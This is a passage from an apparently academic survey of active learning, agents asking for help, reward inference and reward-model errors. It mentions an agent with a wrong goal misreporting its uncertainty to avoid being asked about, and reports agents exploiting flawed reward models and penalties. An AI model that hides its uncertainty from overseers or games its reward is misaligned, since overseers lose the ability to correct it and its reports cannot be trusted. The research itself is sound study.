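Random asking is also hard to beat when the agent's problem is a lack of skill. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. The test versions differed from the training versions or were harder. CoinRun, for instance, changed in difficulty. The agent had no access to the mentor before the test, so the researchers set the thresholds on the training levels by having a weakened copy of the agent ask the agent itself for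 help.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random beat more sophisticated methods in several. Rules based on the agent's confidence significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. The researchers also trained asking policies directly on the test versions, and in 15 environments the policies that saw the raw observations did better than those that saw only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. An agent that learns only to act on its own doesn't seem to learn much usable information about when it needs help.

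The probabilities language models give to their answers are more informative, at least for factual questions. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Models trained for chat were poorly calibrated, meaning that answers given 90% probability were not right 90% of the time. But their answers were more likely to be right when the probability was higher, and this relationship was stronger in more capable models. A learner that asked about its least confident answers would therefore catch more errors than one that asked at random. Each question had one correct answer, though, and the task was clear. A model that misunderstood what people wanted could be confident about the wrong thing, as the CoinRun agent was.

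All of these methods also assume that the agent doesn't try to avoid asking. Plaut accepts that an agent with the wrong goal would probably misreport its uncertainty if asking could interfere with that goal. The proposed remedy, which relies on objective inference, is to train the agent to be uncertain about its true objective so that it has a reason to ask.

### Questions that models can't learn to answer

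In visual question answering, a system receives a picture and a question about it, such as what sport the people are playing. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight methods for choosing which examples to label, with five models and four datasets. The methods included least confidence, entropy, disagreement between several versions of a network, and choosing the examples that differed most from those already labelled. Two of the datasets were small, with 20 possible answers each, all sports in one and all foods in the other. The other two, VQA-2 and GQA, had pools of about 400,000 and 900,000 examples.

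None of the methods reliably beat choosing at random, and some did worse. The researchers varied the size of the seed set from 5% to 50% of the pool in case the models had too little data to estimate their own uncertainty, but the result held. The least-confidence method had a slight advantage with one model on the sports questions. On the same questions, every method did worse than random choice with the only model pretrained on pictures and text together.

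To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on the whole pool and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question during training. For 25 to 30% of the VQA-2 examples, confidence stayed low throughout, so the model never learned them even though it had the labels. They examined a random sample of these hard examples from VQA-2 and GQA, and every one belonged to a recognizable group. Some VQA-2 questions required the model to read text in the picture, and others required outside knowledge, such as what the symbol on a car's bonnet stands for. Some GQA questions had several right answers, such as what is on a shelf holding several things, and others needed a chain of reasoning that the models couldn't manage.

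Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers. Each example may look normal by itself, but the group differs from the rest of the data. Uncertainty scores are high for these examples because the model is never confident about them, and disagreement scores are high too. A method that selects examples unlike the labelled ones also keeps choosing them, because the model never learns to represent them well and they continue to look different.

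Random selection picks collective outliers only in proportion to their share of the pool. Suppose they make up 30% of the pool and the learner can request 1,000 labels. Random selection gives it about 700 labels it can learn from. An acquisition rule that uses 60% of its labels on outliers gives it only 400, and those must improve the model 1.75 times as much, on average, to match random selection.

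The researchers tested this explanation by removing hard examples from the pool. With half the pool removed, the methods learned two to three times as efficiently as random choice. Removing only a quarter or a tenth gave a smaller advantage. This is good evidence that the outliers caused the failure, but it doesn't provide a remedy. The hard examples made up less than a third of the pool, so removing half must have taken out many others. The researchers also identified the hard examples by training on labels for the entire pool, which a learner still choosing what to label doesn't have.

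### When hard examples are worth keeping

The same failure occurs with text. In *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023) used a pretrained language model, RoBERTa-large, to judge whether one passage follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their pool combined 60,000 examples from three datasets, and the learner could request labels for 4,000 of them. No rule for choosing which examples to label consistently beat random choice, either on those datasets or on a fourth that was not in the pool. On the fourth dataset, an entropy rule scored 75.6% and random choice 74.4%, a difference well within the variation between runs. After the researchers removed the hardest examples from the pool, the entropy rule scored 77.8% and random choice 74.2%.

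But Snijders and colleagues also found that hard examples aren't always harmful. In two of the datasets, the hardest examples often had the wrong label or no clear answer. In the third, they mostly seemed to require more advanced reasoning, for example about the dates of events, and a better model could learn from them.

Discarding hard examples is especially risky when the task is ambiguous. A model that has learned to classify birds by their background will have low confidence in the correct label for a landbird over water, just as it would for a question it can't learn to answer. Removing every such example could therefore remove the inputs that show whether the task is to classify the bird or the background. How much the model's confidence changes during training may help separate these inputs from unlearnable ones, since a model can eventually learn the landbird, but that again requires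 its label.

### Irrelevant images in the pool

A pool can also contain inputs that are irrelevant to the task. In *Training Ensembles with Inliers and Outliers for Semi-supervised Active Learning*, Stojnić, Laskar and Tolias (2023) built a classifier for 25 dog breeds from pools in which up to 90% of the pictures came from 700 other classes. When 80% of the pictures are irrelevant, about four in five labels go to irrelevant pictures if the pictures are chosen at random.

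Earlier methods tried to detect irrelevant pictures and avoid asking about them. When the annotator marked a picture as irrelevant, Stojnić and colleagues instead used it as a training example for a 26th class. They trained five networks this way and averaged their predictions to label the rest of the pool. They then trained the networks further on those labels, giving less weight to the uncertain ones. For the next round of questions, they chose pictures on which individual networks disagreed with the average.

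With the extra class, this rule chose far fewer irrelevant pictures even without a separate filter. The networks learned to agree that a picture wasn't a dog, and disagreed mainly about breeds that look alike. Accuracy dropped sharply when the researchers left the irrelevant pictures out of training. Simple entropy still needed a filter, but with one it did about as well as the best rules. When 60% of the pictures in the pool were irrelevant, the full method reached 62.3% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, while an earlier method designed for such pools reached 54.1%.

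A method can avoid irrelevant pictures and still collect labels that aren't useful. One rival method chose the highest share of dogs but did poorly when the pool contained few irrelevant pictures, apparently because the classifier learned little from the dogs it chose. The extra class also works only if annotators can say that an input doesn't belong. They can say that about a picture of a teapot, but someone who wants a system to read signs in photographs can't mark questions about signs as irrelevant just because the model finds them hard.

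### What stronger models change

Better models have removed some of these problems. Stojnić and colleagues found that pretraining on the unlabelled pool added about 30 percentage points of accuracy before the learner asked for any labels, and most of that advantage lasted through later rounds. Pretraining can also improve the choice of what to label, as it did on Waterbirds. Many of the outliers from 2021 existed because models then couldn't read text in pictures or lacked general knowledge, and current models no longer have these limits. But some questions have several right answers however capable the model is, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf holds several things.

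A pretrained learner can also ask about too many outliers. *Active Learning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) studies models pretrained on pictures paired with text. Grouping similar pictures and asking about the most uncertain one in each group worked significantly worse than a method that favored uncertain pictures but stayed close to where most of the pictures lay. The most uncertain picture in a group was too often an outlier.

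When the feedback is comparisons instead of labels, careful selection may now add little. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested active selection during DPO, with the language model writing new responses as training went on. The method chose prompts by entropy, then filtered pairs of responses by the difference in their predicted rewards. It did little or no better than random choice, whichever of several automated judges scored the results. The paper's explanation is that modern models start with strong priors from pretraining and write such varied responses that random pairs are already informative.

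The experiment tested only one selection method and relatively small models, and it is still unclear whether the result holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more. It also measured general performance, which may hardly change if a model gets a few rare inputs wrong. On Waterbirds, rare pictures made careful selection most worthwhile.

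## When does the inferred objective turn out wrong?

Objective inference can produce the wrong goal even if people answer honestly and the right goal is among the candidates. Several reward functions may fit all the answers. A reward model may also learn to score behaviour by a feature that merely accompanied what people wanted, or inaccurately score behaviour unlike any it was trained on.

### Reward functions that fit the same feedback

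On CoinRun's training levels, no number of comparisons can distinguish a reward for reaching the coin from a reward for reaching the wall. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what a learner still wouldn't know after unlimited feedback of a given kind. The remaining uncertainty is harmless if every reward function that fits the feedback leads to the same behaviour.

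Some differences between reward functions are harmless in any environment. Doubling every reward changes no decision. Neither does potential shaping, which adds the following amount to the reward for each step from state s to state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here Φ assigns a number to each state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If Φ measures how close a robot is to a door, the robot gains a bonus when it moves towards the door and loses it when it moves away. Over a whole run, the discounted bonuses add up to an amount that depends only on where the robot started, so the best route stays the same.

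Other differences are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Suppose pressing a button produces tea half the time and coffee half the time, and we infer from someone's demonstrations that a press is worth 1 to them on average. Tea and coffee could be worth 1 each, or tea could be worth 2 and coffee nothing. If a technician adjusts the machine to make coffee nine times in ten, a press is still worth 1 under the first reward function but only 0.2 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action has different consequences in the new environment, then for any average reward you choose, some reward function that fits all the demonstrations gives the action that average reward there. The proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, as they do with tea and coffee.

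Comparing tea with coffee directly would settle that case, but comparisons don't help with situations that never occur in the training environment, such as a coin in the middle of a level.

People's mistakes can make comparisons more informative. Suppose someone likes tea best, then water, then coffee. If they always pick the drink they prefer, their answers reveal only that order, not whether they would rather have water for certain or an even chance of tea or coffee. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make fewer mistakes when their preference is stronger, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the strength of the preference. This works only if people's mistakes follow the model exactly, and the learner would need to repeat each comparison many times.

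According to Skalse and colleagues, most kinds of feedback leave similar gaps in what can be inferred about the objective when they come from a single environment. Collecting feedback in several environments is therefore a more promising way to narrow down the candidate objectives.

### Preferences and irrationality

More environments don't help with a problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. To infer what people want from what they do, a learner needs to know how they turn their wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann represent this as a "planner" p, which takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) explains the observed policy π if p(R) = π. For every reward function R, there is some planner p that satisfies this condition.

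Suppose someone keeps losing at chess. The natural explanation is that they want to win but play badly. But they could also be perfectly rational and want to make exactly those moves, or have no preferences and move out of habit. They could even want to avoid those moves and always pick the worst option. All these explanations predict the same moves in every future game, so we can't tell which is right by watching more chess.

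When several explanations fit a person's behaviour equally well, a common approach is to choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that this approach favours the wrong explanations. Every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the person's policy. An explanation that treats the person as perfectly rational and wanting to do exactly what they do needs little more, since a few lines of code can give a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. A more natural explanation also has to specify the person's biases, which makes it longer. These biases can be quite detailed. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the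 effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Choosing the simplest explanation also can't reliably separate the natural explanation from its exact opposite, because reversing both the goal and the planner adds only two minus signs and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the perverse explanations are close to the simplest possible in any reasonable programming language. They only conjecture that the natural explanation is much more complex, though they support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. Asking people what they want doesn't avoid the problem, because answers and comparisons are behaviour too.

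Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that modest assumptions about people could decide between objectives that fit the evidence equally well. People routinely judge what others want and where they fall short, and they often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The standard model of noisy choice makes such an assumption when it takes the reliability coefficient β to be positive, which rules out people who consistently pick the worst option.

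But an assumption can break the tie in favor of the wrong objective. Suppose someone who wants to exercise stays on the sofa seven evenings in ten. With β equal to 1, the standard model infers that the sofa is worth ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 more than exercise, and more evenings like these strengthen that inference. A learner that allowed for procrastination could infer the opposite. Evans and colleagues, whom Armstrong and Mindermann cite, built learners that infer preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. This helps with the biases the designers thought to include.

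### High accuracy, wrong reward

A reward model can go wrong even when the comparisons are plentiful and correct. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) showed this on three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

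Each task has a known true reward. The researchers trained an expert on it and replaced a share of the expert's actions, from none to all, with random ones, which gave them 324 recordings of widely varying quality. A program compared every pair by true reward, making 52,326 comparisons. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then trained a new agent for a million steps on the reward model's scores. The table compares this agent with one trained on the true reward, averaged over three runs.

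| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Agent trained on | Predicted reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Reward model | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10.0% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Reward model | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60.3% |
| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | Reward model | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1.3% |
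| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97.0% |

In every task, the reward model scored the worse agent higher. The agents had therefore succeeded at earning predicted reward, and the failure came from the reward model.

In almost all the Feeding recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving back toward the person's head coincided with getting closer to the mouth and earning reward. The reward model learned to reward moving back, and the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun it very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked recordings of a folded arm below recordings of a successful reach, but high joint speeds were weakly correlated with high reward in the data, and no recording showed an arm spinning that fast.

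Irrelevant inputs contributed to the failure in Reacher. The true reward there doesn't depend on joint angles or speeds, and the agent improved almost steadily as the researchers removed such features from the reward model's input. Removing irrelevant features didn't help in Feeding, because the reward model misread a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

Noisy answers sharply reduced agents' performance, even though the reward models' accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. The researchers simulated people who often err when two options are close, who give less weight to the start of a recording, who skip pairs in which both options are bad, or who give the wrong answer one time in ten. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse agents than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on fewer comparisons.

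The researchers also hid the food from the reward model in a Feeding experiment. The agent's success rate was 97.3% when the reward model could observe everything relevant and 4.0% when the food was hidden. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so the hidden information was needed only to infer the goal.

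In Itch Scratching, the reward model had to infer what counts as a scratch. More comparisons, a larger network, perfect answers and the removal of irrelevant features were not enough. Performance improved greatly only when the researchers added an input indicating whether the robot had scratched.

### Why a reward model meets unfamiliar inputs

Training an agent on a reward model pushes the agent towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Some of that behaviour is good, but some gets a higher score than it should, and the worst errors are likely to be in situations that the comparisons didn't cover. Training therefore tends to move the agent away from the reward model's training data. A learner that makes label queries encounters unfamiliar inputs when its surroundings change, but a reward model can receive them even in an unchanged environment, because the agent's own training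 produces them.

Tien and colleagues measured this drift with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the situations in the recordings and those the trained agent reached. In Feeding, it was 4.7 when the reward model's inputs included information about the food and 45.7 when they didn't. They also measured how far learned rewards were from the true one, on a scale where zero means equivalent. On the recordings, a reward learned from noisy comparisons was closer to the true one than a reward learned from perfect comparisons (0.136 against 0.165). On the situations that agents reached in training, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130). Testing a reward model only on more data of the same kind can therefore favour the worse model.

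One remedy is to keep collecting comparisons as the agent's behaviour changes, as Christiano and colleagues did. When the recordings are fixed in advance, the learner can at least choose which ones people compare. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) tests this on six small grid tasks with misleading features. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. If the recordings show agents going straight to the goal and stopping there, calm water predicts success, although an agent can calm the water by stopping anywhere.

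The IMPEC method builds a ranking of recordings. It picks the recording whose place in the ranking would be most informative about the reward model, then asks for comparisons until it finds that place. Each placement also implies comparisons with every other recording in the ranking, without further questions. In a water task with lava to avoid, the average return was 17.7 with IMPEC and 8.7 with standard RLHF, using the same number of comparisons, mainly because IMPEC's reward model relied on the misleading feature less often. The evidence is modest, since each result rests on five runs, and all methods did poorly on one task. Choosing individual pairs by information gain often did no better than standard RLHF.

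### Reward models for language

Reward models for language also lose accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) collect several measurements in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. In an experiment by Levine and colleagues, accuracy was 72.3% when prompts and responses resembled the training data. Replacing some words in the responses with random ones reduced it to 65.7%, and translating the prompts into other languages reduced it to 70.3%. Lin and colleagues tested responses written by a different language model and found that the implicit rewards from DPO generalized less well than separate reward models, with accuracy falling by up to 7%. Zeng and colleagues found that a reward model trained on mathematics still worked for physics and chemistry but did much worse on psychology and history.

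Accuracy poorly predicts what happens when a system selects for high scores, so these losses may matter more than they seem to beside the robot failures. The survey cites work by Zhou and colleagues on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models. Models' scores on the test had a correlation of between −0.4 and 0.4 with how well they picked the best of several responses.

Some errors in reward models have persisted despite years of attention. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2. For one test, they had a language model lengthen correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. An older reward model favoured the long versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite bias and too often scored a concise wrong answer above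 a long correct one.

All five reward models also penalized answers that expressed doubt. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. To test for sycophancy, the researchers took only questions that a reward model answered correctly without a suggestion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then preferred the suggested answer between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time, depending on the model.

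Fein and colleagues could correct some of these biases without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activations over long answers and over short ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every activation h:

h − (p · h)p

This reduced the length bias. The same method also reduced the penalty for doubt and, in several models, a preference for answers in certain positions. With all three corrections, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method didn't solve sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or had other drawbacks. The five models have at most 8 billion parameters, so the larger private models at leading companies may behave differently.

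### Penalising uncertain rewards

A system can give less weight to high scores for unusual behaviour in general, instead of correcting one bias at a time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) applies this idea to best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and a reward model picks one. Accuracy first rises with N, then often falls, because a larger set is more likely to contain a bad response that the reward model scores too highly.

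The method trains a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. Its predictions should be worse on unusual responses, so the size of the error serves as a measure of uncertainty. The adjusted score is

r(x, y) − λ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where r is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, T is the actual activations, P is the prediction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1. An odd response with a score of 2 and an error of 1.5 ends up with 0.5, and loses to an ordinary response with a score of 1 and an error of 0.1.

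The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of reasoning problems. The second network trained only on responses to GSM8K problems, so the other two sets were unfamiliar to it.

| Problems | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | With penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
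| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and much of it on BigBench-Hard. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response worked better than using the penalty. The reward model made the choice of response worse on those sets, and the penalty only limited the harm. Part of the penalty's benefit may also come from favouring responses in the required answer format. In one example from the paper, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that ignored this format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place.

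Penalties of this kind don't always work. Tien and colleagues tried penalizing their robots for leaving the training data, but the robots exploited errors in the penalty too and did even worse. The results probably differ because best-of-N sampling only picks from responses the language model would write anyway, whereas an agent in training has a million steps to find a weakness. Yu and colleagues' method also relies on the reward model's own activations. If those don't represent something people care about, just as the CoinRun agent's features probably didn't represent the coin, a change in it may not raise the error.

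### Tying the reward to a person's intent

A penalty for unfamiliarity also steers a system away from new things that people would like. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) instead translates unfamiliar objects into familiar ones. Suppose a person shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and the robot later finds modelling clay, a toothbrush and a dish scrubber on the table. The learned reward covers only the paintbrush. Matching by appearance would select the scrubber, and matching by name would select the toothbrush.

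GIFT works in three steps:

1. A language model, here GPT-4o, compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary movements in the same scenes, such as the shortest path. It describes the intent that explains the difference, for example "pack art supplies".
2. When new objects appear, the language model decides which of them matter for that intent. It matches the clay to the paintbrush and marks the toothbrush and scrubber as distractors.
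3. The robot scores each possible movement with the original reward function, as if the clay were a paintbrush. The reward function needs no retraining.

The researchers tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, measuring how often the resulting reward scored the better of two movements higher. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on packing a backpack and storing things in a drawer, and by 7% on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. The other methods matched objects by appearance, by name, or by asking the language model without giving it the intent. A physical robot arm also prioritized the clay when packing art supplies and a phone when storing valuables.

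The language model in effect supplies the assumptions about people that Armstrong and Mindermann showed are necessary. It has presumably learned from human writing that someone who packs a paintbrush is more likely to want art supplies than objects with bristles. Those assumptions can still be wrong, and Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the model may describe the person's intent too broadly or too narrowly. The model was also given the correct name of every object in the experiments, but a robot using a camera might not identify them all correctly.

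The paintbrush demonstration fits both "pack painting supplies" and "pack art supplies", but the clay should be packed only under the second. GIFT chooses one description and cannot abstain when the evidence is ambiguous. Amin and colleagues suggest letting the robot ask the user further questions, and here one question about the clay would be enough.

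## Which approach needs fewer answers in theory?

Neither approach needs fewer answers in every case. Label queries need few answers when each one eliminates about half of the remaining candidate rules, but in some simple problems almost every label is uninformative. Comparisons can help in those problems. Inferring a goal can help when the goal is simpler to describe than the behaviour that achieves it. Most theoretical results show how the number of answers grows as the problem gets larger or the tolerated error gets smaller. They leave out constant factors, which can matter more than the growth rate in practice.

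### Thresholds and circles

The label complexity of a problem is the number of labels a learner needs to reduce its error rate to ε with high probability. Suppose a pool holds 1,024 photographs sorted from darkest to brightest, and a person calls every photograph above some brightness "day" and the rest "night". The learner asks about the middle photograph. If the answer is "day", the boundary lies in the darker half, so the learner next asks about the middle of that half. The learner finds the boundary after about 10 labels, which determines the labels of the other photographs. *Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) gives an upper limit of log₂ n + 2 labels for n points on a line, including two to check whether the ends of the line have different labels.

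Random labelling needs many more labels than binary search because most of the labelled points fall far from the boundary. After m random labels, the interval that still contains the boundary is typically around 1/m of the line, so reaching an error of ε takes a number of labels proportional to 1/ε. Binary search takes a number proportional to log(1/ε), as *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) notes. For an error of 0.1%, binary search needs roughly 10 labels and random labelling roughly 1,000.

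This saving can vanish in two dimensions. Suppose n points lie on a circle and a straight line separates the positive points from the negative ones. Because a line can cut off any single point from the others, the last point could still be negative even if the other n − 1 are positive. In the worst case, the learner needs all n labels, and to reach an error of ε it needs on the order of 1/ε, the same as with random labelling.

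*Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2012) nevertheless proves that when labels contain no errors, a general procedure can turn any passive learning method into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels. This holds for every nontrivial true rule, including straight lines on a circle. The two results are compatible because the worst case allows the line to cut off a smaller and smaller piece as the tolerated error shrinks. If the line always cuts off a tenth of the circle, the learner needs labels for about 10 random points to find a negative one, then uses two binary searches to find the ends of the negative arc. It needs those first 10 labels only once. But if the line cuts off a thousandth of the circle, the learner needs about 1,000 labels before it can start the binary searches, and this is the situation when distinguishing inputs are rare.

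All these results assume that some rule available to the learner gets every label right. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, drops this assumption and asks how many labels a learner needs to come within ε of the best available rule. The main term is always smaller for active learning, by a factor proportional to the best rule's error rate. If that rule errs on 5% of inputs, the main term for active learning is some constant times 0.05 of the term for passive learning. This settled a question that had driven two decades of research, but the main term dominates only when ε is very small, so the result is of little use for predicting what happens with a budget of a few hundred labels.

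Finding the most useful labels can also take too much computation. *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives an algorithm that comes within a factor of order log N of the fewest labels possible for a list of N rules. It also shows that improving on this factor in general is NP-hard, so no fast method can do it on every problem unless P equals NP.

### What a comparison adds

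In RLHF, people compare two responses or behaviours, while Kane and colleagues study comparisons between two inputs. Suppose a person has a score f(x) for every film x and likes the film if the score is positive. A label query asks whether the person liked a film, and a comparison asks which of two films the person liked more. Films with scores of 10 and 1,000 get the same label, but a comparison shows that the second is further from being disliked than the first.

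A label shows only the sign of f at one input, whereas a comparison shows which of two inputs has the higher f. If f is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, the constant cancels in a comparison, so the answer depends only on the weights and the differences between the two films' features. The learner can then learn about the weights even when the person obviously likes both films. The learner still needs some labels, because an order of preference doesn't show where liking ends and disliking begins.

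For points in a plane, Kane and colleagues give a method that repeats four steps:

1. The learner picks 30 random points from those it hasn't settled and asks for their labels.
2. It uses at most 30 comparisons to find q, the positive point nearest the boundary, and the nearest negative point.
3. It draws the smallest convex shape around the positive points in the sample and extends the two edges that meet at q. Every point in the wedge between them must be positive, because moving from q towards any other positive point in the sample never brings the learner closer to the boundary.
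4. It does the same on the negative side, then removes all the points it has settled.

On the circle, if all 30 labels are positive, the wedge determines the label of every point except those between q and its nearest sampled neighbour on each side. Any isolated negative point must be in one of those two gaps, which labels alone could not have shown.

In general, each round has at least an even chance of settling half the remaining points, so the expected number of answers grows with log n. By this argument, each halving could take an average of two rounds of 60 answers each. That adds up to 1,200 answers for 1,024 points, which is more than labelling every point would take. For a million points, the same calculation gives about 2,400 answers, far fewer than labelling them all. These figures are pessimistic because the method often settles far more than half the points in a round, but they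 show that logarithmic growth alone doesn't guarantee a saving for a small pool.

### Inference dimension

Kane and colleagues use the inference dimension to explain when such methods work. This is the smallest number k such that any k inputs include at least one whose label follows from the answers about the others.

For a threshold on a line, k is 3 even without comparisons. If the two outer points have the same label, the middle point must share it. If they differ, the middle point matches one of them, and the learner can infer that outer point's label from the other two. For straight lines in a plane, k is 5 with comparisons, but no such number exists with labels alone, because a circle can hold any number of points whose labels don't determine one another.

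If k is finite, the number of answers needed grows logarithmically with the pool size n. The learner draws 4k random points and asks for all their labels and their order. If one more random point is added, at least 3k + 1 of the 4k + 1 points each have a label that follows from the answers about the other 4k. The added point is as likely as any other to be one of these, so the answers determine the labels of at least three quarters of the pool on average. Repeating this on the unlabeled points labels the whole pool with on the order of k log k log n answers. If k is infinite, some pools require on the order of n answers.

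With three or more features, k is infinite even when the learner can ask for comparisons. Kane and colleagues construct n points and n + 1 possible boundaries. One boundary makes every point positive, and each of the others makes a single point negative. The order of the points by distance is the same for every boundary, so comparisons can't distinguish the boundaries and the learner has to ask for the label of every point.

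Either of two assumptions restores the saving for half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. If each point can be described in B bits, the learner needs about B log n answers, ignoring smaller factors. If the points have a margin, meaning none is too close to the boundary, the learner needs about d log(ρ/γ) log n answers, where d is the number of features, γ is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, and ρ is the length of the longest feature vector.

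In the first case, for example, 20 yes-or-no features give about a million possible inputs. With labels alone, the worst-case number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, n. With comparisons, it grows roughly as n². No kind of yes-or-no question could do much better, because the number of possible half-space rules grows roughly as 2 to the power of n². But the straightforward method checks every unlabelled input after each round, which takes exponential computing time, and Kane and colleagues leave open whether a faster method exists.

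A large margin doesn't help enough if there are also many features. Kane and colleagues construct a set of n points, with n + 1 features and a margin of at least one eighth, that still requires on the order of n answers. Neural networks often represent an input with thousands of numbers, so the guarantee may be useless for a pool of a few thousand inputs.

A learner that could ask any yes-or-no question could avoid these limits, because it could always halve the list of rules. But a person has to understand the question to answer it. Kane and colleagues cite 1992 experiments by Lang and Baum in which unrestricted queries worked poorly, possibly because many of the artificial inputs made no sense to people.

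### When people make mistakes

These inferences depend on every answer being right. In *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) extend the method to people who make mistakes. They assume that each answer is correct with probability at least ½ + λ, and that repeating a question to the same person gets the same answer, so repetition doesn't help.

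Their learner instead compares many points and looks for the order that contradicts the fewest answers. Points rarely land far from their true place in this order, so comparisons between widely separated points are reliable. The learner keeps a small set of such points and infers other labels from them. If the inference dimension is finite, the number of answers still grows only with log(1/ε).

But the bound also contains the factor 1/λ¹⁰. For a person who errs one time in ten, λ is 0.4 and the factor is about 9,500, before any other constants. When the learner only had to choose from a short list of candidates, the same error rate roughly doubled the number of answers. The larger factor may come more from the method of proof than from the problem, but the bound gives no practical reason to expect few questions.

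Comparisons also make the learner more reliable. Hopkins and colleagues let it answer "I don't know" on a small share of inputs, and with high probability it makes no mistakes on the rest. No finite number of label queries alone can guarantee this for points spread evenly around a circle, even if every label is correct, because a line could always cut off an arc that the learner hasn't sampled.

The logarithmic saving disappears if people's answers approach random guessing near the boundary. The Bradley-Terry model assumes this kind of noise in comparisons. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, with such noise, the number of answers must grow with a power of 1/ε in some cases, with or without comparisons. The main benefit of comparisons is then reliability.

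### Goals that are simpler than behaviour

An agent that has to act can also need fewer answers if it infers the goal instead of learning each move separately. Suppose it has a map of a maze with 100 cells but doesn't know which cell is the goal. A policy gives one of four directions for each cell, so there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies. Specifying one takes 200 bits, while specifying the goal takes fewer than seven. The agent can therefore identify the goal from seven well-chosen yes-or-no answers and use the map to work out every move.

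But a learner that asks for the right move in each cell could need just as few answers if it considered only the 100 policies that lead to some goal. The reduction comes from having fewer candidate policies, and reward functions are a convenient way to narrow them down. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made a similar case in 2000 for inferring a reward function from demonstrations instead of copying the actions.

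*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to explain why language models usually turn out better when developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons and then train the language model on its scores, rather than training on the comparisons directly with DPO. This is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than those comparisons do. Having the language model write more responses doesn't add any human judgements either.

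Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes reach the same result under ideal conditions, where the reward models and policies can express the same set of reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. In practice, the results differed when they trained models to write summaries, even though both routes used the same starting model, comparisons and training algorithm. On the second route, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each text, and the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest formed a new pair for training. This route's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge.

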